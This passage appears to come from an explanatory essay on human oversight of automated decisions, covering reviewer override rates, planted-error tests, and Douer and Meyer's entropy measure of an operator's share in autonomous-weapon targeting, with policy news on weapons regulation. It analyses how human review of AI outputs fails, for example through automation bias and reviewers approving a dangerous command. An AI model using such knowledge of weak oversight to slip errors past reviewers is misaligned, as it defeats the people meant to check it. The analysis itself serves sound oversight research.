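The three reviewers have identical override rates, but the first removes most of the errors, the second removes a fifth and the third adds to them. A low rate can come from a reviewer who approves outputs without checking them or from a conscientious reviewer of an accurate system. The EDPS reports that officers at Durham Constabulary, an English police force, frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. It calls this a classic case of automation bias, which it may have been, but frequent agreement alone doesn't establish that.

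A high override rate doesn't prove that a review is good either, as with the judges whose overrides of their risk tool were no better than random. It does at least show that the reviewers have the power to disagree and use it. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of difficult cases would justify a closer look, since few systems are that accurate.

Independent experts can tell the three reviewers apart by rechecking a random sample of the decisions where the reviewer agreed with the machine. In a sample of 200, they should find about 16 errors for the second reviewer and 20 for the third, but probably none for the first. This works only if the experts can establish the right answer and don't see the machine's recommendation first.

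An organisation can directly test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. It can put them in the ordinary queue and remove them before they affect anyone. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The organisation must also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects. If a reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs, their d′ is about 2.5, which would be a good result.

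Tests that use planted errors need enough of them. Someone who catches 10 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Someone who misses all 20 almost certainly catches few real errors, so small tests are better at identifying reviewers who approve nearly everything than at confirming that a reviewer is good. People look less hard for rare events, so if one case in ten is planted while real errors occur once in 500 cases, reviewers will probably do better on the test than in their normal work. The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones, which may be subtler than those a tester would invent.

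Even when nobody knows the right answer, as with many hiring decisions, an employer can test how much the software's label influences its managers. It could take 200 old applications, label each one green for half of the managers and red for the other half, and ask whom they would interview. If managers reject nearly every application with a red label, even the strong ones, they are following the label. If strong applications do well under both labels, the managers are reading them. This is close to what the GDPR test is about, but it would not show that the managers choose better candidates than the software does.

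## Measuring the operator's share in an automated weapon's decisions

Data protection law requires a reviewer to have real influence on a decision but provides no scale for measuring that influence. The same problem arises with weapons that choose their own targets, over which many governments want people to keep "meaningful human control". Douer and Meyer have proposed a numerical measure of the operator's influence, which they first applied to an automated weapon.

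### The demand for human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored description, without anyone approving the individual strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That person must still obey the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

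The UN's disarmament research institute and other organisations have promoted meaningful human control over automated weapons. As Douer and Meyer summarise it, commanders and operators should have enough information to make conscious decisions and be able to intervene, and designers should build weapons that allow both. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty to preserve human control over the use of force, according to the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force*.

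Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 the convention's expert group finished a report affirming that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The omission matters for human control because an operator who can't predict what a weapon will do has little basis for deciding when to stop it.

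Campaigners then wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On 21 November the convention's review conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

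US policy is looser. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for argument about what is appropriate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on new targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The principles describe an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person would change from a gate to a switch. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the principles because the official was describing current practice rather than the future.

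The policy on autonomous weapons is under revision. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. On 30 September the Pentagon also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply all US forces with autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

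### Limits on targets and area of use

People can also control a weapon before they launch it. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target and by the duration, area and scale of their use. When Douer and Meyer wrote their weapon paper, US policy similarly let supervised weapons choose their own targets only for local defence, such as defending bases and ships.

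Choosing the area and time limit for an attack is parameter-setting, and it can matter more than anything an operator does later. Suppose a weapon attacks 90% of the military vehicles it encounters and 10% of the civilian ones. On a road where 1% of vehicles are military, only 8% of the vehicles it attacks will be military. In an area where 90% of vehicles are military, the figure is 99%. A commander who picks the second area prevents most wrongful attacks without looking at any targets. But the commander has to know who is there, and the time limit matters too because civilians may arrive after the launch.

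### Entropy and the operator's share

Douer and Meyer measure the operator's share in decisions about individual targets. In their model, the weapon's software classifies each object as a target or not. The operator sees the classification, adds their own information and decides whether to engage. The operator's share is zero if their decision can be predicted exactly from the classification, and it grows as the decision becomes harder to predict.

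Entropy measures how hard something is to predict. If X has possible outcomes x with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If an operator engages 20% of objects, the entropy of their action is 0.72 bits. This is lower than the coin's entropy because always guessing "doesn't engage" would be right 80% of the time.

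Let X be the operator's action and Y the machine's output. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the operator's action that remains for someone who knows the machine's output. The operator's share is this remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the operator's action and the machine's output taken together. (Two later papers on the measure misprint H(Y) as H(X) in the last expression.)

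Suppose the machine flags 20 of 100 objects as targets, and the operator engages 18 of those 20 and 2 of the other 80.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty about the action | 20 of 100 engaged | 0.722 bits |
| Uncertainty among flagged objects | 18 of 20 engaged | 0.469 bits |
| Uncertainty among the others | 2 of 80 engaged | 0.169 bits |
| Average remaining uncertainty | 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.169 | 0.229 bits |
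| Operator's share | 0.229 / 0.722 | 0.32 |

The machine's output removes 68% of the uncertainty about what the operator will do. The other 32% is the operator's share.

### The share of a rational operator

Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an operator who makes the best possible use of the machine, applying one threshold to flagged objects and another to the rest. If the operator and the designer value errors the same way, the share depends mainly on how the machine's sensitivity compares with the operator's.

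| Machine's d′ compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| More than three times as high | Close to 0% |

The operator has a larger share in the decision when the operator and the machine are equally poor detectors than when they are equally good, because even a poor operator has little reason to change their mind in response to a poor machine.

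The operator's share is also larger when the operator and the designer disagree about how bad each error is. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10% when both use similar criteria (β) and 40–50% when one criterion is more than ten times the other. An operator who worries much more than the designer about hitting civilians can't fire on the basis of a flag alone, because the machine raises flags on evidence the operator considers too weak.

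In the model, the operator's share is the same whether the weapon needs authorisation to fire or fires unless the operator aborts, provided the operator always acts in time. Suppose instead that the operator in the example is too late half the time, at random. A weapon that needs authorisation will then engage 9 of the 20 flagged objects and 1 of the others, and the operator's share of the outcome rises from 0.32 to 0.59. A weapon that fires by default will engage 19 flagged objects and 1 other, and the share falls to 0.19. The first result is strange, because the operator gains influence by being slow.

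Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be futile. As machines improve, operators will contribute less, even if they formally make every decision. Governments would then have to choose between accepting fully autonomous weapons and limiting autonomy, because requiring a human operator could keep people in the system only to satisfy a rule. Douer and Meyer also expect future weapons to outperform people at telling combatants from civilians, which is plausible. But the laws of war also require a judgement about how much civilian harm a military gain can justify, and being good at detection (having a high d′) doesn't make a machine good at that judgement.

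### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer compared the model with what people do. In the first of two experiments, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They judged whether an item was faulty from the length of a rectangle, helped by a system that showed a red or green light. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half of the students (d′ = 2.3) and hard for the other half (d′ = 1). Every student judged 100 items with a good system and 100 with a poor one.

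In the second experiment, 30 students worked with the hard rectangles and used two systems that were both good at telling items apart. One system had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs, while the other's was so low that it marked 80% of items as faulty, when only about half of those were faulty. After using each system, students in both experiments rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

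| Students' d′ | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d′ = 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | d′ = 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | d′ = 2.3, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | d′ = 2.3, very low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

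Across the six conditions, the theoretical and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but a high correlation shows only that the two rise and fall together. When weak students used a good system with a suitable threshold, their actual share was almost four times the theoretical one. They gave their own judgement too much weight. In the first experiment their joint d′ was 2.0, while the system alone had a d′ of 2.3, so they would have done better by obeying it.

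The students sensed fairly accurately how their contribution varied, with a correlation of 0.94 between felt and measured shares. But the share they felt depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on their measured share. An operator who overestimates a weapon's accuracy might therefore feel less responsible than they should.

### Blame in a cheese factory

An organisation can hold someone fully accountable for an outcome (role responsibility) even if that person contributes almost nothing to it (causal responsibility). Douer and Meyer give several reasons for this gap. The person may lack the authority to do what the role requires, or may have the authority but be unable to understand or control the machine. Even someone who has the authority and can understand and control the machine may rarely have information that would change the outcome.

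*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) looked at this gap in an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor signals that a full tank is empty. Pressing the button then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead climb up and look inside, but if the tank is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

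The dairy gets about 3,900 correct alerts for every false one. The operators thought they could tell from memory, nine times out of ten, whether a tank was empty. But false alerts are so rare that even when an operator remembers a tank as full, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2%. Flushing the tank in that case costs about 11 shekels on average, while checking it costs almost 750. A rational operator should therefore always follow the alert, so the operator's share in the decision is zero by the formula.

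Five people at the dairy judged three imaginary incidents. In the first, a worker obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The control-room operator among the five thought the worker had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the quality manager, finance chief and production worker largely agreed. In another incident, the worker doubted an alert, went to check and found the tank empty. Most of the five thought checking was right, but three still held the worker responsible for the delay, so an operator at that dairy could apparently be blamed both for trusting the machine and for checking it.

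Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal. The respondents may also have been describing the worker's duties rather than causal influence, since the question asked only how "responsible" the worker was. If so, their answers don't contradict a share of zero.

The shift supervisor was also right that the operator could have called. A full tank lasts about four hours, so one call would have revealed the mistake. The calculation leaves out this option. False alerts cost an average of only 1.3 shekels per alert received, so calling about every alert would hardly be worthwhile, but calling about the doubtful ones would be if a call cost less than 11 shekels. The best operator would then sometimes not follow the alert, and would have a share above zero. The calculated share of zero therefore depends on which actions the researchers included as well as on the quality of the sensor.

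*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) provides better evidence on blame. One person in each pair made decisions with an automated system's help while the other watched. Both gave similar estimates of how much the decision-maker contributed. But decision-makers tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limits, while observers took too little account of what the system could do. An investigator who wasn't there may make the same mistake as the observers, and the operator may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

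### Judging a single decision

After a disaster, investigators want to know about one decision, and an average over many decisions may not help them. In 2011 the bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals, and its chief executive resigned. An inquiry found that the bank hadn't acted on an earlier warning from its own systems. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) point out that people often have good reasons to ignore a warning, since many warning systems raise large numbers of false alarms. Douer and Meyer propose two measures of human responsibility for single events.

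The first measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares three probabilities that a target is present: one based on the machine's output alone, one based on the person's own observation alone, and one that combines both. If D is the distance between two such estimates (the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical estimates to 1), then

person's share = D(combined, machine alone) / [D(combined, machine alone) + D(combined, person alone)].

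In their example, the machine has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1.5. The machine signals a target, which by itself implies a 72% chance that one is there. The person's evidence alone implies a 1% chance. Together they imply an 8% chance, which is much closer to the person's estimate. The person's share is therefore 79%, even though the machine is the better detector on average. Someone who judged this case by average sensitivity would have concluded that the person should have deferred to the machine.

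The second measure, "reasonability", compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available. It is 1 for the best action and falls towards 0 as the chosen action gets worse. In the example, the person rejects the machine's signal, and the signal turns out to have been correct. The decision still scores 1, because the odds favoured rejecting the signal by 92% to 8%. Investigators often find this hard to accept once they know the outcome.

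A technical weakness of the reasonability score is that it depends on the units used to value outcomes. The score is e raised to the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's. One action in the paper scores 78% because it is only slightly worse than the best. Expressing the same payoffs in a currency worth a tenth as much would multiply them by ten and lower the score to 9%. Using the score for a weapon also requires someone to put a value on each outcome, including the death of a civilian.

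Both measures assume that conditions stay the same while the person decides. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, model decisions made while conditions change. In their model, a machine has a strong influence only if it is highly sensitive and the person is not, since even an excellent machine is unlikely to change an excellent observer's mind. A decline in the person's own ability, for example through fatigue, can therefore reduce their responsibility, which Saad and Meyer call a "responsibility cliff". The drop can be large. In the earlier model, with a good system, the theoretical share was 47% for students with a d′ of 2.3 and 12% for those with a d′ of 1. An operator who meets a standard for meaningful control at the start of a shift may be well below it by the end.

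### Influence without benefit

The share measures one kind of influence, which is very different from good control. The simple cases in the table illustrate this, using the earlier example of a machine that flags 20 of 100 objects.

| What the operator does | Flagged objects engaged (of 20) | Others engaged (of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the machine | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides it four times | 18 | 2 | 0.32 |
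| Vetoes half of the flagged objects | 10 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Engages one object in five at random | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of the machine | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Never engages | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

An operator who chooses at random whom to kill gets the highest possible score on Douer and Meyer's measure. The machine's output doesn't help predict what this operator will do, so the operator has complete influence in their sense.

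Even a moderate share doesn't measure the quality of the operator's decisions. The operator with a share of 0.32 vetoed two attacks and added two. The share would be 0.32 whether the operator corrected four of the machine's errors, by vetoing attacks on ambulances and adding attacks on missile launchers, or caused four errors by doing the reverse.

The second student experiment provides evidence of this. Students' share was twice as large with the very low threshold as with the suitable one (85% compared with 43%), but their joint d′ was only half as high (1.0 compared with 2.0). A rule requiring operators to have a large share would therefore reward bad design, because a manufacturer could raise the operator's share by fitting a worse sensor or setting a poor threshold.

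Another problem is that an operator who always does the opposite of the machine has a share of zero, because their actions are perfectly predictable from its output, even though they reverse every decision it makes. The share therefore measures how independent the operator's actions are of the machine's output, which isn't quite the same as how much the operator affects the outcome.

An older measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern is closer to the everyday idea of a cause. It gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own action made the difference. If a weapon can't fire without the operator's authorisation, N is zero and the operator is fully responsible for every strike they authorise, however good the machine is. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for system design because it applies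 to one known event after the fact and ignores probabilities. But unlike their measure, it counts an operator who could have stopped a strike and chose not to as a cause of that strike, even if the choice was predictable.

The share also counts any information that the operator and the machine have in common as the machine's contribution. Suppose an inspector in the first experiment had a d′ of 2.3 and never looked at an equally good system. Their share would be about 77%, not 100%, because both would tend to reject the same faulty items. An expert who reaches the right answer independently gets less credit whenever the machine produces the same answer.

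The share also doesn't measure parameter-setting. A commander who confines a weapon to an area without civilians may decide more than any operator does. Yet the human share is zero, because the weapon's output already reflects the commander's limits and then determines every strike. A low share is good evidence that the operator adds little to individual decisions, but other people may still control the weapon in other ways.

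### Assumptions about the operator and the battlefield

The general formula doesn't require a rational operator, and anyone with enough records of outputs and actions can calculate the share. For their predictions about weapons, however, Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is rational, knows the machine's sensitivity and threshold, and has evidence whose errors are unrelated to the machine's. The last assumption fails if the operator only sees a picture from the weapon's own camera, and the operator's real contribution will then probably be smaller than the model predicts.

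The formula also needs stable conditions, so that past frequencies describe the present. Operators learn and tire, and manufacturers update software. In a war the enemy adapts, for instance by putting out decoys once it has learned what the weapon attacks. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it stabilizes, and testing how much it changes under other assumptions. A rough figure may be enough for a designer comparing two systems, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether an operator goes to prison.

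The model also leaves out time. An operator with three seconds to decide has the same theoretical share as one with three minutes, although three seconds is hardly enough to gather any independent evidence.

### Rare disasters

Someone could accept all of Douer and Meyer's calculations and still want an operator to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose a weapon system examines 10,000 objects and flags 2,000, and the operator disagrees with it only once, on seeing that a flagged vehicle is a school bus. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the operator's share is about 0.2%, but most people would say that this operator had made a great difference.

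Such costs still affect the model's result, because they affect what a rational operator should do. In the dairy, obeying every alert is best because a ruined tank costs only 5,040 shekels. If it cost more than about 330,000, the operator should check whenever they remember the tank as full, even though more than 400 such checks would be pointless for each one that found milk. The operator's share would then no longer be zero. But the formula weights the operator's actions only by how often they occur, so a veto that saves a bus full of children counts the same as one that keeps a missile from being wasted on a rock.

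The reply about rare disasters also depends on the operator recognising the disaster. Mackworth's participants missed many of the rare signals they were watching for, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the one dangerous command they were shown among routine requests. An operator who has accepted a weapon's decisions 1,999 times may well accept its decision about the bus too.

A better measure for this purpose would compare total harm with and without the operator, weighting each error by the harm it causes. If the operator saved the bus but also wrongly stopped 20 attacks on missile launchers, whether the operator reduced total harm would depend on what those launchers went on to hit. Making that comparison requires evidence of how operators respond to rare errors, which a record of 10,000 mostly routine decisions can't provide.
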